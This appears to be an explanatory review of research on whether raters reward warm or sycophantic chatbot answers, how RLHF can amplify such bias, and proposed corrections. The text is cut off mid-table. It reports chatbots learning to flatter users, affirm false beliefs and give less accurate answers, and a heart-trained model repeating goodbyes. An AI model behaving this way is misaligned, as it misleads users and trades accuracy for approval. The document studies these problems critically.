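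These results show that people reward agreement, but they don't demonstrate a halo effect, because people can reasonably think better of an adviser who agrees with them. Suppose a user is 70% sure of her answer to a yes-or-no question, and thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or mediocre (right 60% of the time). A good chatbot would agree with her 66% of the time and a mediocre one 54% of the time, so if it agrees, she should raise her estimate of the chance that it is good from 50% to 55%. If she is making a mistake, it is that she was too sure of her answer to begin with. A friendly tone gives her no such evidence when the claims stay the same.

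Agreement and warmth can also work against each other. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss driverless cars with a chatbot that was either complimentary or neutral, and either moved towards the user's opinion or kept a balanced view. Moving towards the user's opinion made the neutral chatbot seem more authentic and raised trust in it, but made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and lowered trust. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found that agreement raised trust in the chatbot's integrity less when its style was warm, though the confidence interval for this interaction only just excluded zero. This may be because people accept either flattery or agreement alone, but become suspicious when they get both.

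Compliments make it hard to vary warmth and sycophancy separately. "Amazing question!" sounds warm, but it is also sycophantic if the question is ordinary. Both experiments by Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne included such praise in their warm versions, so they can't show the effect of friendliness without praise.

### A design that crosses tone with accuracy

To find out whether warmth affects preference labels through judged accuracy, a researcher could write four versions of each answer. The rice question from earlier might produce these:

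| | Neutral tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "Throw it away. Reheating does not destroy the toxin." | "Happy to help, leftovers can be tricky! Throw it away. Reheating does not destroy the toxin." |
| Wrong | "You can eat it. Reheating destroys the toxin." | "Happy to help, leftovers can be tricky! You can eat it. Reheating destroys the toxin." |

The friendly sentence is the same in both warm versions and doesn't praise the user or hint at the answer. In a real experiment, the neutral versions would need a dull sentence of similar length, so that raters aren't just responding to longer answers. All four versions should also be equally assertive, because an assertive tone might affect how many errors raters notice.

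The researcher would then show pairs of these answers to two randomly chosen groups of raters. One group says which answer it prefers, and the other says which is more accurate. The groups are separate because being asked about accuracy could change which answer raters prefer, for example by prompting them to check facts they would otherwise have ignored. The accuracy group also needs to be able to rate two answers as equally accurate. Otherwise, raters who see no difference in accuracy might choose based on tone, which would look like a halo effect.

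Response pairs with the same facts but different tones show how warmth affects ratings in each group, and pairs with the same tone but different facts show how much judged accuracy affects preference. Researchers can use both results to roughly estimate how much of the preference for warmth comes from the halo effect.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that when the facts are the same, the warm version wins 60% of preference choices and 55% of accuracy choices, leaving ties aside. Suppose also that when the tone is the same, the correct answer wins 75% of preference choices and 80% of accuracy choices. In the Bradley–Terry model, warmth adds log(60/40), or 0.41, to an answer's preference score and log(55/45), or 0.20, to its score for judged accuracy. Correctness adds 1.10 to the preference score and 1.39 to the accuracy score, so each point of judged accuracy adds about 0.79 points of preference.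 The halo effect therefore contributes 0.20 × 0.79, or about 0.16, of the 0.41. The remaining 0.25 comes from liking the tone, and would be enough for the warm version to win 56% of preference choices even if nobody mistook warmth for accuracy.

This calculation assumes that the facts influence preference only by changing how accurate an answer seems. That assumption fails for the rice question, because most people who ask it hope to hear "yes". The experiment would need many questions, with the correct answer welcome about as often as unwelcome.

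The search experiment by Yazan and colleagues comes closest to the full design. It crossed warm and neutral versions with correct and wrong content, but each person saw only one answer per question, so nobody chose between two. Cheng and colleagues collected quality ratings, but for disputes with no fact to look up. None of these experiments produced preference labels, and it is unclear whether anyone has published a study that combines the full design with such labels.

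### Discernment and readiness to believe

In a simpler version of the accuracy test, raters see one answer at a time and judge whether it is correct. A warm tone could make them worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, or more willing to call any answer correct. Psychologists can separate these effects using signal detection theory, a method for studying decisions under uncertainty.

The method treats each answer as giving the rater some impression of how credible it is. Correct answers seem more credible on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap, and the rater says "correct" whenever the impression passes some cutoff. Write H for the share of correct answers that raters call correct and F for the share of wrong answers that they call correct. The function z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, measured in standard deviations. Then

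Sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

Criterion = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

Sensitivity measures how well raters distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, and zero means that they can't. The criterion measures how readily they say "correct", and lower values mean they say it more readily.

In a hypothetical experiment, raters who see neutral answers accept 84% of the correct ones and 31% of the wrong ones as correct. The z values of 0.99 and −0.50 give a sensitivity of 1.49 and a criterion of −0.25. With warm answers, the percentages rise to 88% and 42%. The last two rows of the table show what would have happened if only the sensitivity or only the criterion had changed.

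| Condition | Correct answers judged correct | Wrong answers judged correct | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | 84% | 31% | 1.49 | −0.25 |
| Warm tone | 88% | 42% | 1.38 | −0.49 |
| Only readiness changes | 89% | 40% | 1.49 | −0.49 |
| Only sensitivity changes | 83% | 33% | 1.38 | −0.25 |

Most of the change comes from raters being more willing to say "correct". That alone would raise the share of wrong answers they accept from 31% to 40%, which is nine of the eleven points. The loss of sensitivity alone would raise that share by only two points, and would slightly lower the share of correct answers they accept.

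The search experiment's results look similar. Warmth raised the odds that people agreed with the chatbot by similar factors whether its answer was correct or wrong. This suggests that warmth made people more willing to accept what the chatbot said but did little to change their ability to spot errors. The comparison is loose because participants in the search experiment could look things up and had four options to choose from.

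A small loss of sensitivity is also hard to detect. With 500 independent judgements for each of the four kinds of answer, the change in readiness in the invented example would be nearly four times its standard error, but the change in sensitivity would be smaller than its standard error. An experiment would need about 5,000 judgements for each kind of answer to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss of sensitivity, and more if each rater made many of the judgements.

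Greater readiness can have two causes, which affect preference labels differently. Warmth might make each answer seem more credible, or it might lower the rater's cutoff for calling an answer accurate. Judgements of single answers can't distinguish these causes, but comparisons between two answers can. If warmth only lowers the cutoff, it gives neither answer in a pair an advantage. If it makes an answer seem more credible, the raters in the invented example would pick the correct answer as more accurate about 85% of the time when both answers are neutral, 80% when only the wrong one is warm, and 88% when only the correct one is.

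## Signs of warmth in preference labels already collected

The experiments on tone did not record preference labels, but researchers already have hundreds of thousands of them from public websites and training datasets. They can audit these labels by checking whether raters tended to choose the warmer answer. An audit draws on real choices about a wide range of questions, but nobody varied the tone on purpose, so the warmer answer usually differs from the other in more than warmth.

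### How an audit works

The researcher first scores both answers in each pair on tone and on substance, usually with a language model as the judge. Substance here means how well an answer does what the user asked. The researcher then takes the differences between the scores and fits a logistic regression, which finds the weights that best predict the raters' choices. The formula extends the Bradley–Terry model:

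log odds that A beats B = (sA − sB) + t × (tone of A − tone of B) + q × (substance of A − substance of B)

Here sA and sB are the general strengths of the chatbots that wrote the two answers, and t and q are the coefficients on tone and substance. The odds ratio for tone is exp(t). Without the strength terms, t would be too high when friendly chatbots win for other reasons.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, used this method to adjust the website's ranking for length and formatting. They divided the difference between two answers' values by the sum of those values, because a gap of 20 tokens (the fragments of words that models process) matters more between short answers than between long ones. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 20/1,020, or 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 20/60, or 0.33. They then normalised the features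 to make their coefficients comparable, and found that length had by far the largest.

A positive coefficient for tone could reflect a liking for warmth or a halo effect. Warm answers may also be better in ways that the substance score misses. For example, a chatbot that understands a user's problem might write a more sympathetic and more useful reply. Li and colleagues give a similar warning about length, since an answer that sets out its reasoning is longer and may also be better. A coefficient near zero is ambiguous too, because raters' opposite tastes can cancel out.

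### Flattery and substance in HUMAINE

HUMAINE is a continuing study by Prolific, a company that recruits people for research and AI evaluation. Prolific therefore has a commercial interest in finding that ordinary people are good judges of chatbots. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers data collected up to June 2026, with 50,769 decisive votes (those that named an overall winner) on 51 models. The 23,707 participants came from the United Kingdom and the United States.

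*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), an earlier paper by three of the company's staff on 28 of the models, describes the procedure. Each participant picks a topic and writes to two unnamed models at once, for at least three turns. The participant then says which model was better, or that they tied, on task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and trust, ethics and safety, and also picks an overall winner. None of these five judgments is about warmth alone or factual accuracy alone.

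For the audit, a language model scored the conversations on features that participants had not rated. The table gives odds ratios for an advantage of one standard deviation, based on the 49,383 votes that had these scores. The last column converts the controlled odds ratio into the share of votes that an answer with that advantage would win against an otherwise equal one.

| Feature | Odds ratio, all votes pooled | Odds ratio, model strength controlled | Share of votes won |
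|---|---|---|---|
| Substance (achieving the user's goal) | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

The pooled figure for sycophancy is too high because it mixes the effect of flattery with the effect of the chatbot's overall strength. If chatbot X beats chatbot Y in 60% of votes because it explains things better, and X also praises its users more, the more flattering answer wins 60% of the time even if no rater cares about praise. After controlling for model strength, the estimated effect of flattery is positive only if X wins more than its usual 60% when it flatters more than usual. With this control, the effect of sycophancy falls from 0.285 to 0.113 on the logarithmic scale of the Bradley–Terry model.

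Prolific attributes the inflated pooled odds ratio to "weak models that happen to be sycophantic", but such models would lower it, because weak models lose more often and their flattery would look like a handicap. The pooled figure would be too high only if the more flattering answers tended to come from the stronger models. That is hard to reconcile with Prolific's statement that models that rely on flattery rank near the bottom. The controlled figure is the better guide in either case.

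The true effect within a model could be somewhat larger than the odds ratio of 1.12 (95% interval 1.10 to 1.15), because errors in the sycophancy scores usually shrink odds ratios toward 1. They shrink the within-model ratio more, because the difference in flattery between two particular answers is harder to measure than a model's average over hundreds of answers.

Flattery does not seem to predict winning merely because flattering answers are better. Its correlation with the substance score was only 0.04, and controlling for substance left its effect unchanged. Engagement with the user (odds ratio 1.23) and attention to the user's own situation (1.17) also predicted winning after the same control. Prolific treats engagement as a mark of quality, distinct from agreeableness, but a judge could easily find a friendly answer more engaging, so the engagement score may include some warmth.

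Prolific also compares two kinds of win. In a "taste win", the more effective answer wins without being longer or more flattering. In a "cheap win", a less effective answer that is longer or more flattering wins. Taste wins were 2.49 times as common. Prolific says surface features decided 6.6% of contests in mid-2025 and nearly 9% in 2026. If these contests are the cheap wins, the two kinds together make up less than a third of all votes, so the ratio leaves out most of them.

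### One impression or several

Prolific ran a factor analysis of the five HUMAINE ratings and found that a single factor explains 65% of their variance. If all five were equally correlated, the correlation between any two would be about 0.6. Prolific interprets the factor as a halo effect, in which participants mostly record one overall preference five times.

The factor analysis can't establish that. One of the five ratings is the overall winner, which should agree with the others because it is meant to sum them up. An answer that does the task better may also really be clearer and more reliable, which would be a true halo. The 65% is a share of variance among ratings, so it doesn't limit how accurately votes can be predicted, though Prolific suggests it explains why its best attempts were right only 66% of the time. The two percentages also aren't comparable, because a predictor that guesses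 is right half the time.

The pattern within each vote is more informative. Prolific sorted 48,864 decisive votes by whether each of the four specific ratings agreed with the overall choice:

| Pattern | Share of votes | What the participant recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep | About 42% | All four ratings favoured the winner, or three did and one was a tie |
| Focus | About 41% | Some ratings favoured the winner and the rest were ties |
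| Flip | About 17% | At least one rating favoured the loser |

In the flips, participants preferred one answer while recording that the other was better in some respect, so their overall preference did not determine every rating. Many focus votes also suggest that participants judged some qualities separately. In one common type, people chose the friendlier answer even when it accomplished less, and they seem to have liked its tone without mistaking it for better work. Petrova and colleagues found that 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety were ties, compared with 10% for the overall winner. A strong halo effect would have produced fewer ties, because participants would have called the winner more trustworthy too.

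Sweeps are harder to interpret, since one answer may have been better in every way. But the patterns depend partly on the rater. Among 9,681 participants who made at least two comparisons, people repeated their earlier pattern 2.7 times as often as chance would predict, even with different models and topics. This suggests some of the agreement between the ratings comes from how people fill in the form.

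### Friendly tone on Chatbot Arena

HUMAINE's main audit measures sycophancy, so it provides little evidence about chatbots that are friendly without flattering anyone. LMArena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, came closer to measuring warmth in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025). It used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort chatbots' replies into five tones. "Positive" meant friendly, supportive and slightly cheerful, and "very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic and encouraging. LMArena told the model to ignore what the user had written and how cheerful the subject was.

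They then added the tones and the number of emojis to the earlier regression, which already controlled for model strength, length and formatting. The second column shows the results without the controls for length and formatting.

| Feature | Coefficient, all controls | Coefficient without length and formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
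| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Emoji count | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Answer length | 0.2381 | Left out |

Raters slightly favoured friendlier answers, and emojis made almost no difference. The coefficient for length is more than eight times the one for a very positive tone. The tone coefficient falls by about a third once the regression includes length and formatting, so part of the apparent preference for enthusiasm was a preference for length and formatting.

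The size of these effects depends on how the researchers scaled the features. Chen and colleagues built on the earlier method, in which each feature is a difference divided by a sum and then normalised, but they don't explain in their post how they scaled the tones. If the coefficients are per standard deviation, as is usual, an increase of one standard deviation in "very positive" raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 50.7%, while the same increase in length raises it to 55.9%.

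A complete change of tone would have a larger effect, because it covers more than one standard deviation and because an answer that becomes very positive also stops being neutral. If the standard deviation were 0.5 for both tones (an invented figure), replacing a neutral answer with a very positive one would add 2 × (0.0285 + 0.0258), or about 0.11, to the log odds. The very positive answer would then win about 53% of votes against an otherwise equal neutral one.

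The effect looks much larger in the raw votes. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, but these percentages also reflect every other difference between the answers, such as length and the strength of the chatbot. Very negative answers also beat negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to users who ask a chatbot to insult them for fun, so an answer can win because it has the tone the user asked for.

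Chen and colleagues acknowledge that positive answers may also be better, and their regression includes no measure of substance. The results on length are another reason for caution, since longer answers did better on Chatbot Arena in 2025 but slightly worse in HUMAINE. The platforms differ in their models, their participants and how long people talk before voting, so a preference found on one may not hold on the other.

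### Why other audits disagree

An early audit, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), found that raters reward agreement. The researchers took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then fitted a regression to predict the raters' choices from the results. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it had not seen, roughly as good as a large preference model trained on the same data.

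In the regression, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. A rise from 50% to 56% is an odds ratio of about 1.27. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest, and raters also favoured truthful answers. The regression did not control for which model wrote each answer. It also doesn't separate sycophancy from justified agreement, because users are often right.

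Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found in *What's In My Human Feedback?* that whether raters prefer informal answers depends on the dataset. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits the difference between two answers into a few recognisable features, and had a language model describe each feature in words. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant. Informal answers did better in the Reddit and Chatbot Arena data but worse in HH-RLHF and PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people from 75 countries.

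The setting probably explains much of this. PRISM's organisers encouraged participants to discuss contested subjects such as abortion and religion, where jokes and exclamation marks are out of place. Community Alignment is also a dataset of conversations about values. Features closer to warmth also had mixed effects, as the table shows. Some of the smaller estimates may be due to chance.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning |
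|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Takes an optimistic view and leaves out criticism | +12 points |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of concrete guidance | +10 points |
| PRISM | Offers general emotional support instead of practical advice | +7 points |
| HH-RLHF | Gives substantial advice instead of brief, enthusiastic affirmation | +6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Leaves out pleasantries and commentary | +5 points |
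| Community Alignment | Focuses on emotions, empathy and mental well-being | −5 points |

Most of these features combine tone with content. For instance, when a Reddit user prefers encouragement to guidance, the two replies differ in content as well as friendliness. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, so their results can't show whether warmth makes people overlook a wrong answer.

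Another audit of HH-RLHF, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026), found almost no correlation between whether raters chose a response and its sentiment (about 0.017) or its use of polite phrases (−0.007). This need not contradict the audits that found an effect, because correlations of this kind are small even when a feature matters. They compare all chosen responses with all rejected ones, so differences between prompts add a lot of noise. For example, replies about a bereavement and a birthday party will differ in sentiment regardless of what raters prefer.

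If the answers in a pair differed in sentiment as much as two answers picked at random, a correlation of 0.017 would correspond roughly to an odds ratio of 1.05 per standard deviation. Answers to the same prompt are usually more alike than that, so the odds ratio could be higher. By the same calculation, Prolific's odds ratio of 1.12 would correspond to a correlation of only 0.04. The sentiment result is therefore compatible with a small preference for a positive tone. The measurements may also be crude, since the same analysis classified about 72% of both chosen and rejected responses as refusals, which seems far too many.

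*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) audited a reward model trained partly on HH-RLHF, instead of the votes themselves. It regressed the model's scores on features of each text, controlling for the prompt. Positive sentiment was among the features that raised the score most, although it correlated only weakly with the choices in HH-RLHF. The model may have learned this preference from its other training data.

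*HUMT DUMT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) reports the clearest result in the opposite direction. They measured how human-like a text is by whether GPT-2, a small language model, gives it a higher probability after "he said" or "she said" than after "it said". They measured warmth in a similar way, comparing speakers such as "the friend" and "the mentor" with speakers such as "the stranger" and "the dictator". Across five preference datasets, the answers that people preferred were on average less human-like and less warm. In PRISM, where the gap was widest, preferred answers were about 4% less human-like, except in exchanges of greetings, where they were 3% more human-like.

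The comparison matched answers by prompt but did not control for which model wrote them. One published example pairs "No problem, I can help you with that!" from Llama-13B with a direct answer from a stronger model, Claude-v1. Raters may have chosen Claude's answer because it solved the problem. If weaker chatbots open with more pleasantries, warmth will look unpopular even among raters who enjoy it. HUMAINE's pooled figure has the same error in the opposite direction.

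A follow-up experiment by Cheng and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained a model to sound less human-like and compared it with the original on 500 prompts. Raters preferred the less human-like version for 40% of prompts and the original for 36%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some raters described the original as "friendly" or "engaging", while others called it "too friendly" or disliked a machine that pretends to care. The retrained version also included more information, so tone was not the only difference between the two.

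### What the audits measured

The audits disagree partly because they measure different things. The table sorts them by whether the feature concerns warmth or sycophancy.

| Audit | Feature | Concerns | Controls | Association with being chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Friendly or enthusiastic tone | Warmth | Model, length, formatting | Small, positive |
| Cheng and colleagues | Resemblance to a warm speaker | Warmth | Prompt | Small, negative |
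| Oprea and Bâra | Sentiment, polite phrases | Warmth, roughly | None | Near zero |
| Movva and colleagues | Informality, encouragement | Partly warmth | Length | Depends on the dataset |
| Prolific | Unfounded praise and agreement | Sycophancy | Model, substance | Positive |
| Sharma and colleagues | Agreement with the user's beliefs | Sycophancy, roughly | Other features of the answers | Positive |

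The evidence that raters reward sycophancy is stronger than the evidence that they reward warmth. Two audits with different raters, models and methods found that pleasing the user makes an answer more likely to be preferred. Only one audit measured friendliness while controlling for both the model and length, and it found a small effect. The two traits are also hard to separate, because a language model that judges tone may count praise as friendliness.

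### Do crowds reward substance or pleasing answers?

There is a good case that crowds mostly reward substance. In HUMAINE, an advantage in substance had about twice the effect of an equally unusual advantage in flattery. When Prolific recalculated its ranking without the benefits of flattery, length and unfounded confidence, the new order correlated at 0.99 with the old one. Chatbot Arena votes give some support as well. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to judge which answer in each pair showed more of various traits, then measured how well these judgements agreed with users' votes. The five traits most associated with winning, which did not include friendliness, were structured formatting, length, factual correctness, use of examples and confidence.

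This case depends on how well language models judge substance, because none of these audits checked the facts independently of such a judge. If a fluent but wrong answer fools both the rater and the judge, the audit counts the vote as a reward for substance. Agreement between them shows that raters value what looks like good work, which in the rice example might include a confident statement that reheating destroys the toxin. Formatting, length and confidence can also accompany substance, but they are not substance themselves.

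One reason to think that raters really do reward pleasing answers is that the effect in HUMAINE persisted after controls for model strength and substance, with an interval that excludes zero. The stable ranking does little to counter this, as Prolific points out, because a ranking only compares models with one another. If every developer trained on the same labels and every chatbot became more flattering, the order could stay the same. Prolific also found that surface features decide a growing share of contests, probably because the leading models are now closer in quality.

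Both cases can be right, since the effect of flattery depends on how close the answers are in other respects. If two answers come from equally strong models, and one is a standard deviation better in substance while the other is a standard deviation more flattering, HUMAINE's controlled odds ratios imply that the one with better substance wins only about 53% of the time. If its advantage in substance shrinks to less than about half a standard deviation, the more flattering answer is more likely to win. Developers who compare two drafts from the same chatbot will often have pairs this close.

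## How a small bias in labels can grow during training

In HUMAINE, an answer one standard deviation more sycophantic than an otherwise equal rival won about 53% of votes. This preference is weak, but training can amplify it because training pushes the chatbot to raise its score, and flattery or friendliness can raise the score of every answer slightly. The preference would do little harm if training instead taught the chatbot to match the raters' votes.

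### How training reweights answers

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what this pressure does to a chatbot's answers. A number β (beta) sets the balance between raising the average reward and the penalty for straying from the original chatbot: the larger it is, the weaker the penalty and the harder training pushes towards high scores. The chatbot that best strikes this balance gives each answer to a prompt the probability

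new probability = original probability × exp(β × reward)/Z

Here Z is the average of exp(β × reward) over the original chatbot's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In this idealised picture, training makes high-scoring answers more common and low-scoring ones rarer, but creates no new ones. If one answer scores a point more than another, its probability relative to the other's rises 2.7-fold at β = 1 and 148-fold at β = 5.

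Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes a feature more common exactly when the feature is positively correlated with the weight exp(β × reward) among the original chatbot's answers. For a feature that is either present or absent,

change in share = p × (1 − p) × (m1 − m0)/Z

where p is the share of the original answers that have the feature, m1 is the average weight of those answers, and m0 is the average weight of the rest. The term p × (1 − p) is close to zero if the original chatbot almost always or almost never shows the feature. A chatbot that firmly gives the right answer whatever the user believes therefore has little sycophancy for training to amplify.

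When β is small, the feature spreads if answers that have it score higher on average, but when β is large, a few exceptional answers can reverse this. Suppose every warm answer scores 1, while 99 in 100 plain answers score 0 and the other scores 5. Warm answers become more common at β = 1 but less common at β = 2, where the rare high-scoring plain answers outweigh them.

The theorem applies to any feature, including warmth, length and the number of exclamation marks, but the paper's experiments cover only agreement with a user who is wrong.

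### A worked example with warmth

Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are warm, and warmth adds 0.113 to an answer's reward. This is the natural logarithm of 1.12, the odds ratio for sycophancy in HUMAINE. Training multiplies the odds of a warm answer by exp(0.113 × β). The table also shows chatbots that were rarely or usually warm before training.

| β | Warm share, starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
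|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 53% | 91% |
| 10 | 26% | 76% | 97% |
| 20 | 52% | 91% | 99% |

At β = 1, the chatbot that starts at 50% ends up warm 53% of the time, which is also how often raters choose the warm answer in a pair. At β = 20, it is warm 91% of the time, although the raters' preference is as weak as before. The penalty for straying does not prevent this, because moving from 50% to 91% adds about 0.046 to the average reward and only 0.019 to the penalty.

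A small bias toward warmth can grow even when raters care far more about substance than tone. If warm and plain answers are equally good on average and vary equally in quality, the differences in quality cancel out of the calculation, and the share of warm answers is the same however much raters care about substance. Warm answers lose share only if they tend to be worse in ways that the reward model detects. A bonus from a halo effect grows just as fast as one from liking the tone.

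Treating warmth as present or absent, with all else equal, is a simplification. Warmth comes in degrees, and a rater who likes a kind opening may dislike a gushing one. The bonus for friendliness without flattery may also be smaller than 0.113. With a bonus of 0.03, close to LMArena's coefficient for a very positive tone, the share at β = 20 would be 65%. The values of β are illustrative, since their effect depends on the scale of the rewards.

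### From votes to a reward gap

Predicting whether a feature will spread requires knowing whether the labels give it a higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues show that this depends only on pairs in which one answer has the feature and the other lacks it. They take the log odds that raters choose the answer with the feature and average them over all such pairs for the prompt. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters' choices perfectly, this average equals the gap in mean reward. If the model fits badly, the average still predicts the direction of the gap, as long as it is large enough compared with the model's errors.

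Averaging log odds can give a different result from counting wins. Suppose the warm answer wins 60% of the time in nine mixed pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where it makes a cheerful joke about a bereavement. It wins 54% of votes overall, yet the average log odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09. The reward model would therefore score warm answers slightly lower on average, and gentle training would make them rarer. An auditor who saw only win rates would expect them to become more common.

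Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that labels from people who wrote the prompts themselves will make chatbots more sycophantic than labels from independent raters will. Someone who holds a mistaken belief is likely to put it in the question and then prefer the answer that agrees with it. They did not test this conjecture, which is close to the open question that Lambert credits to Schulman.

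### What the reward models preferred

Shapira and colleagues ran experiments with factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the chatbot's reply. In one, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes". For each prompt, they had a chatbot write 64 answers after telling it to support the user and 64 after telling it to put accuracy first. They then scored all 128 answers with public reward models trained on human preferences.

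On roughly 30–40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the user had a higher average reward than answers that corrected the user. The figure was similar for three reward models of very different sizes. On most prompts the reward favoured correcting the user, so training on those prompts should reduce sycophancy.

The two sets of instructions may also have produced different styles. Shapira and colleagues did not control for sentiment or length, so they acknowledge that part of the gap could reflect a preference for an encouraging manner. Some of what they measured as a reward for agreement may therefore be a reward for warmth.

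They next used best-of-N selection to test whether the gap predicts behaviour. A chatbot writes N answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger N applies more pressure, much as a larger β does. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had the higher average reward, and less sycophantic on the others. A chatbot trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

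The best-of-N result supports the theory, but the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers, so a match is not surprising. The theory assumes unlimited preference data, a reward model flexible enough to fit the data, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Real training meets none of these conditions, and a chatbot may also learn to give answers that score well only because the reward model overrates them.

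### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose to cancel the amplification by changing the reward. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. On prompts that contain such a belief, the corrected reward is

reward − λ × A, where λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m1/m0))

and m1 and m0 are now the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. If training would not increase agreement, λ is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise the penalty is just large enough to hold agreement at its original level. Applied to warmth in the example above, the formula gives λ = 0.113 at every β, which is exactly the bonus.

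This penalty yields the chatbot closest to what ordinary training would have produced, among all those no more sycophantic than the original. It leaves in place any sycophancy the original already had. Calculating λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so they also derive a single penalty that holds agreement steady on average.

In practice, the developer must detect both the false belief and the agreement. This is hard when an answer endorses a claim by implication, and training may teach the chatbot to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not train a chatbot with their penalty. They cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made best-of-N answers less sycophantic. No one has yet tested whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of a chatbot's other abilities than a cruder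 one.

### Training on hearts

Meta has measured how a warm tone grows when users reward it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies from the company's chatbot would receive a heart emoji. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of replies, often to encouraging ones and friendly goodbyes. The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model, which differed only in how much weight the heart score had alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

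| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The most visible change was a more "positive and bubbly" tone, which a sentiment classifier confirmed. The replies also had more exclamation marks but were about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

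The goodbyes show how training can magnify the effect of a small pattern in users' reactions. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because people often gave one at the end of a pleasant conversation. The version with the heaviest weight used the word almost four times as often as the baseline, and sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had not finished talking.

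This is good evidence that user feedback can make a chatbot warmer, but hearts differ from preference labels because a user reacts to a single reply without seeing an alternative. The fall in helpfulness doesn't establish a loss of accuracy, because the helpfulness score came from another reward model and Han and colleagues did not report checking the facts in the replies.

### Does more warmth cost accuracy?

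Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this directly in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (preprint 2025; *Nature*, April 2026). They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite ChatGPT's 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They then trained Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o to imitate the rewritten replies.

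The original models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 35% of questions, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase on unmodified questions was 7.4 points, so the increases of 10 to 30 points given in the abstract seem to describe the worst-affected cases. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points.

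The warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a user's false belief. When users stated a wrong answer along with the question, the warm models had an error rate 11 percentage points higher than the originals. The training examples may have contributed to this, because Ibrahim and colleagues counted validating language as part of warmth. The models may therefore have learned to endorse users as well as to be friendly.

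Further training can damage a model, whatever tone it teaches. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style: direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models were consistently more accurate than the warm ones, and their error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The warm models also kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, though Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

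This experiment trained models to imitate warm replies, so it shows what may happen to accuracy if a chatbot becomes warmer in this way. It used no preference labels or reward model, so it can't show that raters' liking for warmth makes chatbots less accurate.

### A reply with a neutral control

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth caused the errors. They argue that the earlier study needed a control trained on the same conversations with no change of tone. They built a larger dataset of 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained two versions of each of three small models, one on the original replies and one on warm rewrites. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three question sets that both studies used. Each cell gives the model's score before training, after neutral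 training and after warm training.

| Question set | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
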